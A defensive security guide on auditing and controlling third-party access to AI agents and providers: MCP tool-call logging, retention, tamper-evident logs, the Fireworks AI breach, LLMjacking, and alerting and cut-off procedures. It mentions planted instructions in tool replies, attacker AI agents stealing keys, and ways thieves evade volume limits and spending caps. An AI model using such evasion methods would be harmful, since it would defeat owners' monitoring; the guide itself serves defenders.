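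The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets more specific rules, though authorisation is optional. When a web-based tool server uses it, the agent's application must send a token issued for that server with every request. The server must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass on the tokens it receives. This last rule also helps attribution, because if a tool server forwarded the agent's token to a calendar service, the calendar's log would show the agent as the requester instead of the tool server.

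The July version also changes how applications identify themselves. The preferred identifier is now a web address where the login service can read a description of the application. The older method, dynamic registration, is still available but is being phased out. It could give the same application a new identifier each time it registered, so a monitor might see 50 identifiers for one product.

Tool servers that run on the same machine as the agent usually fall outside these rules. They take credentials from the local environment, such as a key in the computer's settings, so the log may show only the key's owner. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that a June 2026 extension lets a company's own login system grant access to approved web-based servers. That should put the record of who received access in one place.

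### One tool call and its record

A customer asks the retailer's support agent when an order will arrive. The agent sends the order number and address through the retailer's gateway to a tool on the free delivery-date server. The gateway checks that the server and tool are on the approved list, forwards the request and passes the server's reply back to the agent. It then writes this record.

| Field | Value in this call |
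|---|---|
| Identity | Support agent, live version 41, acting for customer reference 7f3a |
| Third party | Delivery-date server, with its inventory number and web address |
| Source | The support agent's own network address |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:31.482 UTC, lasting 240 milliseconds |
| Resource | Delivery estimates |
| Action | Tool call |
| Tool name | get_delivery_date, with the fingerprint of its approved description |
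| Parameters | Order number in full, address in coded form |
| Volume | One request, 412 bytes sent, 96 bytes received, one result |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 14 |
| Session | Conversation number and trace number |
| Outcome | Success |

The gateway should write the record, because a compromised agent could leave out its own calls. It should also record refused requests, which may be the first sign that an agent or supplier is trying something new. As in the inventory, the record should list credentials only by their identifiers.

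Applications should identify themselves in each MCP request and servers in each reply, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), but either can give any name. The retailer should therefore log the claimed name beside the identity it has checked, which for the delivery-date server is only a web address.

AIUC-1's E009 requires companies to log sessions, but the July version of MCP removed the protocol's own sessions and their identifiers. The operator now has to fill the session field with a number it creates to link the calls in a conversation. The protocol documents a standard place for a trace number. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a trace can follow a call from the application through the tool server to whatever the server calls next. The retailer would see those later steps only if the server's maintainer shared them.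 The same standard allows extra information to travel with the trace, and the retailer should keep customers' names out of it because the tool server will receive it.

Parameters show what the agent sent, but they often contain personal data. The retailer can replace the address with a code it calculates using a secret key. Calls about the same address then have the same code, so an investigator can connect them. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, is weaker because someone could hash every address in a town and look for a match.

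Logs of third-party activity should record the number of records retrieved as well as the number of requests. A supplier can fetch 40,000 customer records in a single database query, which would appear as one request in a log that counts only requests.

### What AI providers' logs supply

AI providers usually separate records of account changes from records of model use. OpenAI's audit log, which customers have to turn on, covers events such as logins, new API keys and changes to users or projects. It doesn't list every call to a model. Usage reports give totals by key, project and model, which can show unusually heavy use of a key but not the content of the requests.

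Amazon Bedrock's standard activity log records which identity called which model, when and from what address, but not the prompt or answer. A separate log can store both, but it is off until the customer turns it on. A company that turns it on only after an incident cannot recover the earlier prompts and answers from its own logs.

These logs also cover only what happens within the provider's service. They may show that a model requested a tool call, but if the operator's software carried out the call, only the operator's log can confirm that it happened. They usually don't show what the provider's own staff viewed. Google Cloud separately logs its staff's access to customer content for many of its services, which is a useful precedent to raise with smaller suppliers.

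Before relying on a provider's log, the retailer should make a test call with a known key and find the resulting record. It should note which fields the record contains, how long it takes to arrive, and whether it still identifies the caller when the request comes through a shared gateway. If the gateway uses one provider key for every team, the provider's log will show only the gateway, not which team made the call.

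### Metadata or full prompts

Metadata would be enough to investigate the Sunday night incident because the number of records reveals the misuse. If a tool's reply contains hidden instructions, an investigator needs the reply's text, because metadata would show a successful call followed by a strange payment, with nothing to connect them.

The retailer logs 2 million events a day. At 1.5 KB of metadata per event, that comes to 3 GB a day, or about 1.1 TB a year. With full prompts and answers, an average event might take 20 KB, for a total of 40 GB a day, or about 14.6 TB a year. The retailer could also keep metadata for a year and full text for only 30 days.

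| What the retailer keeps | Written per day | Written per year | Held at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata for a year | 3 GB | 1.1 TB | 1.1 TB |
| Full text for a year | 40 GB | 14.6 TB | 14.6 TB |
| Metadata for a year, full text for 30 days | 43 GB | 15.7 TB | 2.3 TB |

At an assumed price of 2 cents per GB per month, storing 14.6 TB would cost about $290 a month. Making logs searchable usually costs more. If a log-analysis service charged $2 for each GB it received, metadata would cost about $2,200 a year and full text about $29,000. The retailer can send only the metadata to that service and put the full text in ordinary storage, where an investigator can retrieve it by its trace number.

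Much of the full text is repeated because an application usually resends the conversation so far with each call to the model. If a conversation has 18 calls and each adds 2 KB, logging every call in full takes 342 KB, while storing only the new text takes 36 KB. An investigator can still rebuild what the model saw from the new text if the retailer also logs any point where the application shortened or summarised the conversation.

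Privacy and secrets are stronger reasons than cost for limiting the full text of conversations in logs. A security team will never read most of a year's conversations, which contain many customers' addresses and complaints. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Automatic redaction helps with API keys, which often have a recognisable format, but it can easily miss a password typed mid-sentence. Access to the full text therefore needs to be more restricted than access to the metadata.

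The retailer can set different recording rules for different paths. The delivery-date server handles 200 calls a day, so even at 20 KB each, a year of full exchanges takes only about 1.5 GB. Its replies are also the most likely to contain instructions planted by an outsider. Keeping those replies for a year and customers' conversations for 30 days seems a better use of storage than applying one rule to both. An operator that wants a HITRUST certificate may have less freedom, because HITRUST's draft requirement calls for the exact input and output.

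### How long to keep the log and how to protect it

The Salesloft Drift case shows why short retention is risky. The data theft began on 8 August 2025, and Google warned of it 18 days later. A customer with a 30-day log then had 12 days before the first entries from the theft disappeared. Salesloft's own investigation had to go back to March, but a 90-day log checked on 1 September would have had nothing from before early June.

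Keeping metadata for a year is a reasonable minimum. The retailer also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, because text kept for only 30 days may be deleted while staff are still working out what happened. The suspension should cover only the affected paths, since keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely would create a new privacy problem.

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to link its records in a chain. The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, from each record and the previous record's hash. If someone edits record 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match.

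An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from record 500 onwards. To make this detectable, the retailer can send the latest hash to a separate account every minute. At 32 bytes per hash, this takes about 46 KB a day. The separate account should have different administrators and write-once storage, which blocks changes until a set date. An intruder could still alter records written since the last hash was sent, or stop new records, so the retailer should also number the records and check that they keep arriving.

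None of this makes the original entry true. If the gateway records the wrong identity, the chain preserves the wrong identity perfectly.

### When the supplier holds the only log

The labelling firm's staff read the retailer's samples on the firm's own computers. The retailer can see that the firm downloaded 2,000 files on Monday, but only the firm can see which employee opened or copied them elsewhere. The retailer can obtain the firm's records, move the work to a place it can monitor, or send less data.

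A contract should state which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how soon it must provide them. A clause that promises "logs on request" is too vague. The retailer could ask for a daily export that lists named users, times, files and actions. It could also ask the supplier to keep the records for twelve months and deliver them within 24 hours if either company suspects an incident. The retailer should request a sample export before signing, since the supplier may not discover that its product can't produce one until it tries.

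If the supplier refuses, the retailer can have the firm's staff work in a system the retailer runs and record each file they open. For tool servers and inference providers, the retailer can get its own copy of each request and reply by sending traffic through a gateway.

Comparing the two companies' counts can also reveal activity missing from one log. Suppose the retailer's gateway records 900,000 model calls in a day, but the inference provider's usage report lists 912,000 under the same key. Differences in time zones and repeated requests may explain some of the gap. If they don't explain all of it, someone else may be using the key from outside the retailer's network, where the gateway can't record the calls.

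A supplier's log can be incomplete or wrong, and the supplier may have reasons to play down a breach. The retailer should store its copy of each export as it arrives, so that it can detect later changes. If a supplier offers no records and the data is sensitive, the retailer should remove the sensitive parts before sending it. For example, the delivery-date server may need only a postcode to estimate an arrival date, so the retailer could stop sending it full addresses.

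## Detecting misuse when the credentials are genuine

Even a complete log of a supplier's activity doesn't show which actions the supplier itself took. In October 2026, Uber had alerts switched on in the cloud environment it had built for the inference provider Fireworks AI. Someone with Fireworks' credentials copied drivers' licence details from it, and no alert went off.

### The Fireworks AI incident

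On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without authorisation. According to David, the intruder had reached environment variables in evaluation jobs, and these variables held API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, an update a month later listed account and billing information as affected too, along with datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts.

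The attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks the same day. The stolen data included images of driving licences, with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports at least 16,236 affected drivers, based on state filings, while Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000.

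A second intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day, an attacker used that incident to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customers' data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day.

Fireworks told Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, about the breach on 2 November. The first analysis suggested that the attackers had reached only synthetic test data, but Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it held there. On 8 November, Fireworks confirmed that the stolen data included transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI assistant, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). Notion said the breach affected under 1% of its workspaces. It also said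 that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain its data, but did not explain in its notice why Fireworks still had the transcripts.

Cursor, a coding-tool company, had issued Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used the key to copy records of coding agents' sessions, some of which contained unredacted credentials. Those credentials gave access to several of the software services that Cursor uses. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours, reached at most 5,000 users and tried to install a permanent back door on their computers.

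TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor's monitoring detected anomalous activity and that Cursor revoked the Fireworks key, but by then the attacker already had a credential that could publish extensions. It is unclear whether the monitoring detected the copying from the storage area or only the later use of what the attacker found there.

### Why no alert went off at Uber

Uber told Iowa's attorney general, in a filing quoted by ITPro, that alerting was enabled in the environment but did not trigger because the attacker used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system".

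Alerts commonly look for repeated failed logins, a request that the account's permissions forbid, or a storage area that someone has opened to the public. An attacker with a working credential sets off none of these, because the system confirms that the credential is genuine and that its holder may read the file. The environment also existed so that Fireworks could work on Uber's data, so file transfers to Fireworks were probably routine.

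The filing shows that the credentials were valid, that alerts were on and that none fired. The phrase about data flows suggests that the reads passed through Fireworks' own systems and so came from familiar network addresses, but this is an inference. The public accounts don't give the addresses, the number of files or the rules behind Uber's alerts.

The notices also differ on where the data was. According to the Iowa filing, Uber's cloud security team oversaw the environment. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* cites a notice to California's attorney general, according to which the hackers used the credentials to enter Uber's account with the provider. Uber could have logged and checked every read if it ran the environment, but it may have had no log to check if the account sat on Fireworks' systems.

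Some press reports attribute the stolen credentials to a Fireworks employee, but Fireworks calls them only "internal", which could equally describe a program's key. The difference affects detection because activity at an unusual hour is more suspicious from a person than from a program, which often runs at all hours. Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first got the credentials. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists tighter controls on creating new credentials among Fireworks' later fixes, which suggests but doesn't prove that the attacker had been able to create some.

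Each of the three companies traces its incident to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* connects Notion's transcripts to the attack through the cloud provider, more than two weeks after the attacker read Uber's data.

### Fixed limits

The easiest way to detect that someone other than the owner is using a valid credential is to list what the owner never does and raise an alert when any of it happens. The inventory already contains most of the facts needed for this list.

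Restricting a key to certain networks catches someone who copies it and uses it elsewhere. This works well for the retailer's inference key, which should be used only from the retailer's own servers, so the retailer can block all other addresses. It works poorly for a supplier that runs on a large cloud, because the permitted range may include thousands of the cloud's other customers. It does not catch an attacker working from inside the supplier's systems.

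Limits on login hours work well for accounts used by people. A contractor who works from 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays is active for 50 of the week's 168 hours, so any login during the other 70% of the week warrants a phone call. The limits don't help with the ticket-summarising service, because it runs day and night.

Limits on which resources a third party can access help detect exploration. The labelling firm needs only one storage area, so if its cloud role tries to list the others, somebody is looking around. These limits won't detect a thief who wants only what is in the permitted area.

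Volume limits catch bulk copying, but a thief can avoid them by copying slowly. The retailer's alert for the summarising service is set at 3,000 records a day, so a thief could take about 2,700 a day on top of the service's own reads and copy 40,000 in 15 days without triggering it. Adding a limit of 5,000 records a week would extend that to nearly 14 weeks. A weekly limit is worth adding because it gives the other detection methods more time to work.

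### Stolen AI access and spending limits

Of the fixed limits, only the one on spending addresses a form of misuse with a criminal market behind it. This is LLMjacking, which means running AI models on someone else's account, usually with stolen credentials. According to the security company Sysdig, LLMjacking emerged in May 2024 and has since grown into an underground marketplace. Fireworks believes that its intruders were in this business. If so, the drivers' licences were probably a by-product.

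One group typically steals the keys and another sells the access. Google's researchers call the sellers LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen keys and use them to pass on subscribers' requests. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night can only make a profit at that price by using stolen keys.

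Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz traced two stolen keys and found light use followed by heavy use. Within 30 minutes of the theft, a single request from a home internet address tested the keys of several organisations at once. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked, before use jumped on the fourth day to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key surfaced after a week in what looked like a resale pool, and one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours. At list prices, the two cases cost over $100,000.

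Resellers need volume to make money, so their activity shows up in the bill even when other metrics don't reveal it. In Wiz's two cases, the cost was roughly 6 cents per successful call. In a case that Google investigated, an attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million, or just under $2 a call. Because the cost per call differed about thirtyfold, the number of calls is a poor measure of the damage.

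Suppose the retailer pays $1,800 a day for its 900,000 model calls, an average of $75 an hour. If a thief copies the key and repeats the pattern of Wiz's first case, the retailer's calls rise by 71%. An alert set at twice the daily norm would miss this. But the thief will probably use more expensive models than the retailer does. If those cost 6 cents a call, spending rises to about 20 times the normal rate, and an alert set at $300 an hour would go off after 12 minutes.

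That assumes the provider reports usage immediately. Billing figures can arrive hours late, and at the rate in Google's case each hour of delay would cost around $125,000. A hard cap is safer than an alert because it stops usage even when nobody is reading alerts. But it can also shut down the retailer's own support agent on a busy day, so the retailer should put tight caps on test keys and a looser one on the live key.

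The thief must also be unable to change the cap. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who got round rate limits by creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page. Caps on individual credentials don't stop this, so the retailer needs a cap on the whole account that only administrators can raise. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* found this arrangement at Anthropic, where ordinary users of Claude Code could not see or change spending limits. Many companies give developers more control. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* quotes a director at the security firm Unit 42 saying that developers' accounts can combine high spending limits with permission to create new keys.

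Unusual spending can also be the first sign of a supplier's breach. After an intruder got into a cloud account at Braintrust, which helps companies test their AI systems, three customers reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers, according to SecurityWeek.

Spending limits miss the testing stage because a tester making 120 calls a day would add only about 0.01% to the retailer's traffic. The source limit works much better here because the first test request came from a home internet address. In Wiz's first case, that limit would have given the victim more than three days' warning.

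### Comparing activity with the supplier's past

A baseline sets the alert threshold from the supplier's own record, whereas a fixed limit depends on somebody choosing a good number. For the summarising service, the retailer could use the past four weeks, when the service read an average of 300 records a day and was within 40 of that on most days. An alert at 420, three standard deviations above the average, is far tighter than the fixed limit of 3,000.

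A baseline can cover behaviour as well as volume. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers at the security company Entro left working Amazon cloud keys in public places to see what attackers would do. Attackers who found a key began by listing the AI models it could reach. The retailer's support agent calls the same model all day and has no reason to list models, so a single such request would be a useful warning.

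Comparing a supplier's current use with its past use works poorly for new suppliers, which have no history. If a theft began before the recorded history, the baseline includes it as normal use. The same happens if a thief increases the volume slowly enough while the baseline keeps updating. A second comparison, with use during the period when the access owner last reviewed the path, helps detect these slow increases.

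Legitimate changes in workload can also make a baseline unreliable. In the weeks before Christmas, the retailer's tickets might triple, and the summarising service would exceed its baseline every day. Someone would probably raise the threshold to stop the alerts and forget to lower it in January. The retailer can avoid this by tracking records read per ticket, which should stay near one however busy the shop gets.

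### Comparing activity with the agreed purpose

A stronger test builds on that ratio by checking whether each action had a reason. For each customer record the summarising service read, the retailer can look for a new ticket from that customer. On the Sunday night, roughly 300 of the 40,000 reads would have had one.

This check needs no volume threshold, so it also catches a thief who takes only ten records a day. It takes more work to build, because the retailer has to join its ticket system to its database log and handle the mismatches. For instance, a customer may write from a second email address, or the service may reread yesterday's records after a crash. Allowing two days' leeway would remove many of these mismatches.

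The check fails when misuse matches the service's normal work. An attacker inside the summarising service could copy the 300 records it legitimately reads each day and collect nearly 110,000 in a year, all with matching tickets. Activity at the database would look normal because the copying would happen inside the service. For the same reason, Notion had little chance of detecting the theft of its transcripts, which were on Fireworks' side.

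### Decoy records and keys

A decoy is a record or key with no legitimate use, so any access to it is suspicious. The retailer could add 200 invented customers to its database of 500,000. These customers never open tickets, so the summarising service never needs to read their records. A thief who reads 40,000 records at random would hit about 16 decoys. Even a slower thief reading 2,700 a day would have roughly a two-in-three chance of hitting one on the first day and a 96% chance within three days.

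Decoy keys work where thieves look for credentials. The retailer could put one in the traces it sends to its observability service. The key would open nothing but would raise an alert if anyone tried it. Cursor's attacker used credentials from old session records, and a decoy among them might have given Cursor an early warning. Somebody tested both of Wiz's keys within half an hour, so the warning might have come quickly.

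Amazon runs decoys on a much larger scale, with a network of fake services that includes imitations of the gateways companies use to reach AI models. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, attackers' AI agents contacted these decoys and sent them records of their own operations, which Amazon used to warn customers who might have been targets. The evidence was excellent, but a decoy can't detect attackers until they contact it, and the campaign had been running for about a month, since 3 October, when Amazon disrupted it on 5 November.

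Decoys are also useless for detecting misuse by a supplier that routinely reads everything. The labelling firm opens every file in its storage area each Monday, so it would open any fake ones too. Decoys can also cause false alarms within the retailer, for example if the marketing team emails all 500,000 customers, so the retailer has to exclude invented customers from its own routine jobs.

### Statistical anomaly detection

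The most laborious method is to look for unusual combinations of activity. Each day, the software measures how each credential is used, including the records read, the active hours, the network addresses and the order of the requests. It learns from past months which combinations are common, scores each new day by how rare its combination is, and raises an alert when the score exceeds a cut-off.

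Suppose the summarising service reads 410 records on a Tuesday from its usual address. That breaks no limit and is just within the baseline. But the requests come from unfamiliar client software and go through the database in order of customer number, whereas tickets arrive in no particular order. An analyst who saw all of this together would be suspicious, and a good model might flag it too.

The model's weaknesses come from the same flexibility. It needs plenty of history, it treats any theft in that history as normal, and it often gives no reason for a high score. Many rare events are also innocent, such as a supplier's software update. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* similarly warns that one indicator alone is not proof, in reference to a client program that investigators had linked to recent abuse.

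Published error rates mostly concern employees' accounts rather than suppliers' credentials. *Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI* (Bowman, Laprade and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that looks for intruders moving from machine to machine with valid logins, using login records from a small simulated network and a large real one. The model detected 85% of the malicious logins and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the innocent ones, while simpler methods detected 72% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. A supplier's token that reads one database all day produces a different pattern of activity, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same figures. It can measure its own by having a tester misuse a few credentials and counting the alerts.

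### Why most alerts are false

Because real misuse is rare, even an error rate of about 1% can make most alerts false. If each of the retailer's 40 access paths counts as one credential, a year contains 14,600 credential-days. Suppose a thief is active on two of them. A method that detects 80% of bad days will find 1.6 of the two on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 14,598, it produces about 146 false alerts, and only about one alert in 92 is real.

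| False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 146 | 1.6 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 14.6 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 52% |

Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would add only 0.4 of a true alert a year, so almost all the improvement has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reaches the same conclusion about computer intrusions in general. With a million log records a day and two intrusions, Axelsson calculated that a useful detector could raise at most about one false alarm per 100,000 records.

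The number of false alarms therefore depends on what the retailer counts. A 1% false-alarm rate per credential per day means about three alerts a week. The same rate per event, with 2 million events a day, means 20,000 alerts a day. A vendor that advertises "99% accuracy" should be able to say whether the figure is per credential per day or per event.

Three alerts a week, at 45 minutes each, take about 110 hours a year, which is manageable. The greater danger is that after 60 false alerts in a row, the person on duty will close the next one without investigating it. An alert with a 1% chance of being real is still worth investigating, because it is about 80 times as likely to involve a thief as a day picked at random.

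A simple second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose the retailer automatically compares each flagged day with the agreed purpose, and this check keeps 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. About 7 false alerts and 1.3 real ones remain, so 15% are real. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Two checks that both count records would be wrong on the same days.

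Narrower permissions improve the figures in two ways. The first, and less important, is that they reduce the number of credential-days. If 12 of the 40 credentials belong to people who need access on only 20 days a year, enabling those credentials only on those days cuts the total to 10,460. A 1% false-alarm rate still produces 105 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are real rises only from 1.1% to 1.5%.

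The larger gain comes from restricting access so that unusual behaviour is forbidden. If the summarising service's token worked only for customers with an open ticket, the database would refuse the other 39,700 reads. A legitimate service seldom requests records it isn't allowed to read, so refusals make good alerts. If changes like this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% across the smaller total, the retailer would have about 10 false alerts a year, and 13% of all alerts would be real. Missed thefts would also do less harm, because the thief could reach only that day's customers.

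The Fireworks incident shows that narrow access can limit the damage from stolen credentials, but can also expose credentials that give wider access. According to Uber, the stolen credentials opened none of its other systems. Cursor's read-only key also gave narrow access, until the attacker found credentials in the files the key could read.

### Which methods could have flagged the Uber reads

The table assumes that the attacker read the data in an environment that Uber controlled, as the Iowa filing has it.

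| Method | It could have worked if | Facts needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Source network | The attacker connected from outside Fireworks' usual addresses | The addresses of the reads and of Fireworks' normal work |
| Hours | Fireworks' jobs ran on a schedule and the reads fell outside it | The time of each read and the schedule |
| Resources | The attacker tried files or storage areas that Fireworks did not use | What Fireworks normally opened, and any refused requests |
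| Volume or baseline | The attacker read far more than Fireworks normally did | The number of files on 7 October and on ordinary days |
| Spending | Very unlikely | The cost of the transfer |
| Agreed purpose | Uber could match each read to a job that it had requested | The list of jobs for 7 October |
| Decoys | Fireworks had no reason to open every file | How Fireworks chose its files |
| Anomaly detection | The order, speed or software of the reads was unusual | Several weeks of detailed read logs |

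Uber's phrase about data flows seems to mean that the attacker sent the requests through Fireworks' own machines. If so, the source-network check looks weak, because the requests would have come from the right address. If the attacker instead copied the credentials and used them elsewhere, this check would have been the simplest to set up and the quickest to raise an alert.

Whether a volume check would have detected the copying depends on how Fireworks normally used the collection. If it usually processed 1,000 new licences a day, copying 150,000 at once would have been 150 times the norm, and even a crude limit would have caught it. If it reread the whole collection every night to test a model, a full copy would have looked like the usual nightly job. The decoy check also depends on normal use, because a supplier that routinely reads the whole collection opens the decoys too.

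Monitoring spending would have revealed almost nothing, because moving 150,000 images out of cloud storage costs only about $14, assuming 1 MB per image and 9 cents per GB.

Comparing reads with the agreed purpose seems the best way to detect this misuse, provided that Uber started the jobs itself. A read without a matching request would then have stood out regardless of its address, time or size. If Fireworks decided when to fetch files, Uber could have checked the reads only if Fireworks shared its job records, and the attacker might have been able to create false entries in those.

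Every check in the table except spending also requires a log of individual reads. Amazon's storage service keeps this log only if the customer turns it on. Scott Piper of Wiz compared six smaller cloud providers and found that only two supplied such logs, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. If Uber had no read log for 7 October, better alert rules would not have helped.

Even if one of these alerts had fired immediately, it might not have protected the drivers. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, and an immediate alert could have brought that forward by about two days. That would have helped only if the copying took long enough for someone to interrupt it. At 100 images a second, copying 150,000 images would take 25 minutes.

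## Cutting off access and dealing with the supplier

An alert limits the damage only if someone has the authority to act on it. AIUC-1's requirement on third-party access has no step for cutting off that access, so the retailer has to write its own procedure and decide in advance who may carry out each part.

| Step | Who may decide | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Person on duty, with the path's owner | Nothing, but a thief may still be copying data |
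| Suspend the path | Person on duty, or software for paths agreed in advance | Whatever depends on that path |
| Preserve logs | Person on duty; a lawyer ends the hold | Privacy deadlines for deleting data |
| Replace secrets | Owner of each system that accepts them | Any program still using an old secret |
| Search for onward use | Head of security | Nothing, but it takes up skilled staff |
| Restore or end the connection | Head of security and the manager who pays for the service | The service itself, if the retailer ends it |

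### From the first alert to a decision

To confirm an alert, the person on duty asks the path's owner whether the activity has an innocent explanation. Confirmation can take most of a day. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, learned on the morning of 16 May 2026 that someone claimed to have stolen its code. The company took nine hours to confirm the theft and about two more to suspend the credentials it knew to be affected, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The retailer could set a time limit, so that if the owner can't explain the activity within 15 minutes, the person on duty treats the alert as real.

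Staff should also check that a supplier's warning is real, because a fake one could trick them into sending new keys to an attacker. They should call a number from the inventory instead of replying to the message. Nor should they assume they are unaffected because no warning has arrived. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice that the Salesloft Drift breach had affected it, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

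Suspension should cut off no more access than is needed to stop the misuse. For the ticket-summarising service, that means cancelling one database token and ending its open sessions. Suspension causes more disruption when several programs share an account. After a breach at the hosting company Railway exposed customers' Google Cloud keys, EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) noted that disabling a service account stops access immediately but interrupts every workload that uses it. Suspension can also remove features that customers use. ITPro reports that Notion switched off its Insights feature after the Fireworks breach because Fireworks had handled the classification behind it.

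The retailer then suspends deletion of the affected logs, saves the current settings and asks the supplier to keep its own records. If malware has infected a computer, staff should disconnect the machine and copy its disk before they revoke any tokens. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, describes malware that starts wiping files when someone revokes a token. This is a single, fairly weak source, but disconnecting first has little downside.

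The secrets to replace include the third party's own credentials and any others it could have read, such as keys in traces. Missing even one can leave an attacker with a way in. Grafana Labs replaced its exposed credentials on 11 May and believed it had found them all. Three days later, an attacker used the one it had missed and went on to copy its entire codebase.

A key can also stay active after a team decides to cancel it. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to AI models, accidentally published a master key on 27 May 2026. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. An attacker used it on 10 October and, 11 days later, released a malicious version of LiteLLM that was downloaded about 49,000 times. LiteLLM (2026) has since begun signing its releases without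 a stored key, which leaves one fewer secret to steal or replace.

Testing whether the old keys still worked would have caught LiteLLM's mistake. After a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, the security firm Safeguard advised users to check that their old keys returned an error. It also recommended creating new keys before revoking old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. That order keeps services running but gives a thief more time to use the old key. It suits a key that might have leaked, but if someone is already misusing the key, it should be revoked before a new one is created.

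The search for onward use covers every replaced secret, starting from the earliest date the supplier might have lost it. It should also cover anything that would survive the replacement, such as new accounts, new keys and altered code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attacker who stole METR's model key also added their own login key to the server. Cancelling only the model key would have left the attacker able to log in.

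The retailer should restore access only after it knows how the attacker got in, and the new credential should have narrower permissions than the old one. Grafana Labs applied a similar rule to its own repositories. It froze all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze eight days later, one repository at a time. Each repository first had to pass a full review and switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

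### Automatic or human-approved suspension

On the Sunday night, the ticket-summarising service was reading about 333 records a minute. If an alert had gone off at 3,000 records and software had suspended the token a minute later, the loss would have been about 3,300 records. If a person had taken an hour to respond to the alert, the loss would have been about 23,000.

Suppose each exposed record costs the retailer $5 in letters, phone calls and credit monitoring. An hour's delay costs $100,000. If the retailer cuts the service off over a false alert, staff have to read tickets without summaries. If that adds three minutes to each of 300 tickets a day and staff cost $30 an hour, the retailer loses about $19 for each hour the service is off.

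Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the cost of an hour's delay and *W* the cost of an hour's wrong cut-off. Suspending immediately is cheaper when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). For this service, the threshold is about 0.02%, or one real alert in 5,000. Even if an exposed record cost only 10 cents, the threshold would still be just under 1%. Software should therefore suspend this token without asking anyone.

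The live model key is a harder case, because cancelling it stops the support agent. If the agent handles 50,000 conversations a day and each failed one costs $2 in staff time and lost sales, cancelling the key by mistake costs about $4,200 an hour. The cost of delay depends on the thief, so the table uses the rates from the key thefts that Wiz and Google investigated. It assumes that a person needs an hour to decide.

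| Path | Wrong cut-off, per hour | Delay, per hour | Suspend immediately if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket-summarising service | $19 | $100,000 | 0.02% |
| Live model key, at the rate in Wiz's first case | $4,200 | $1,600 | 72% |
| Live model key, at the rate in Google's case | $4,200 | $125,000 | 3% |

When spending on the live key rises moderately, a person should probably decide whether to cut it off, but software should cut it off when spending is extreme. If the retailer keeps a spare key ready and can switch to it in five minutes, a wrong cut-off costs about $350, and the threshold at Wiz's rate falls from 72% to 18%.

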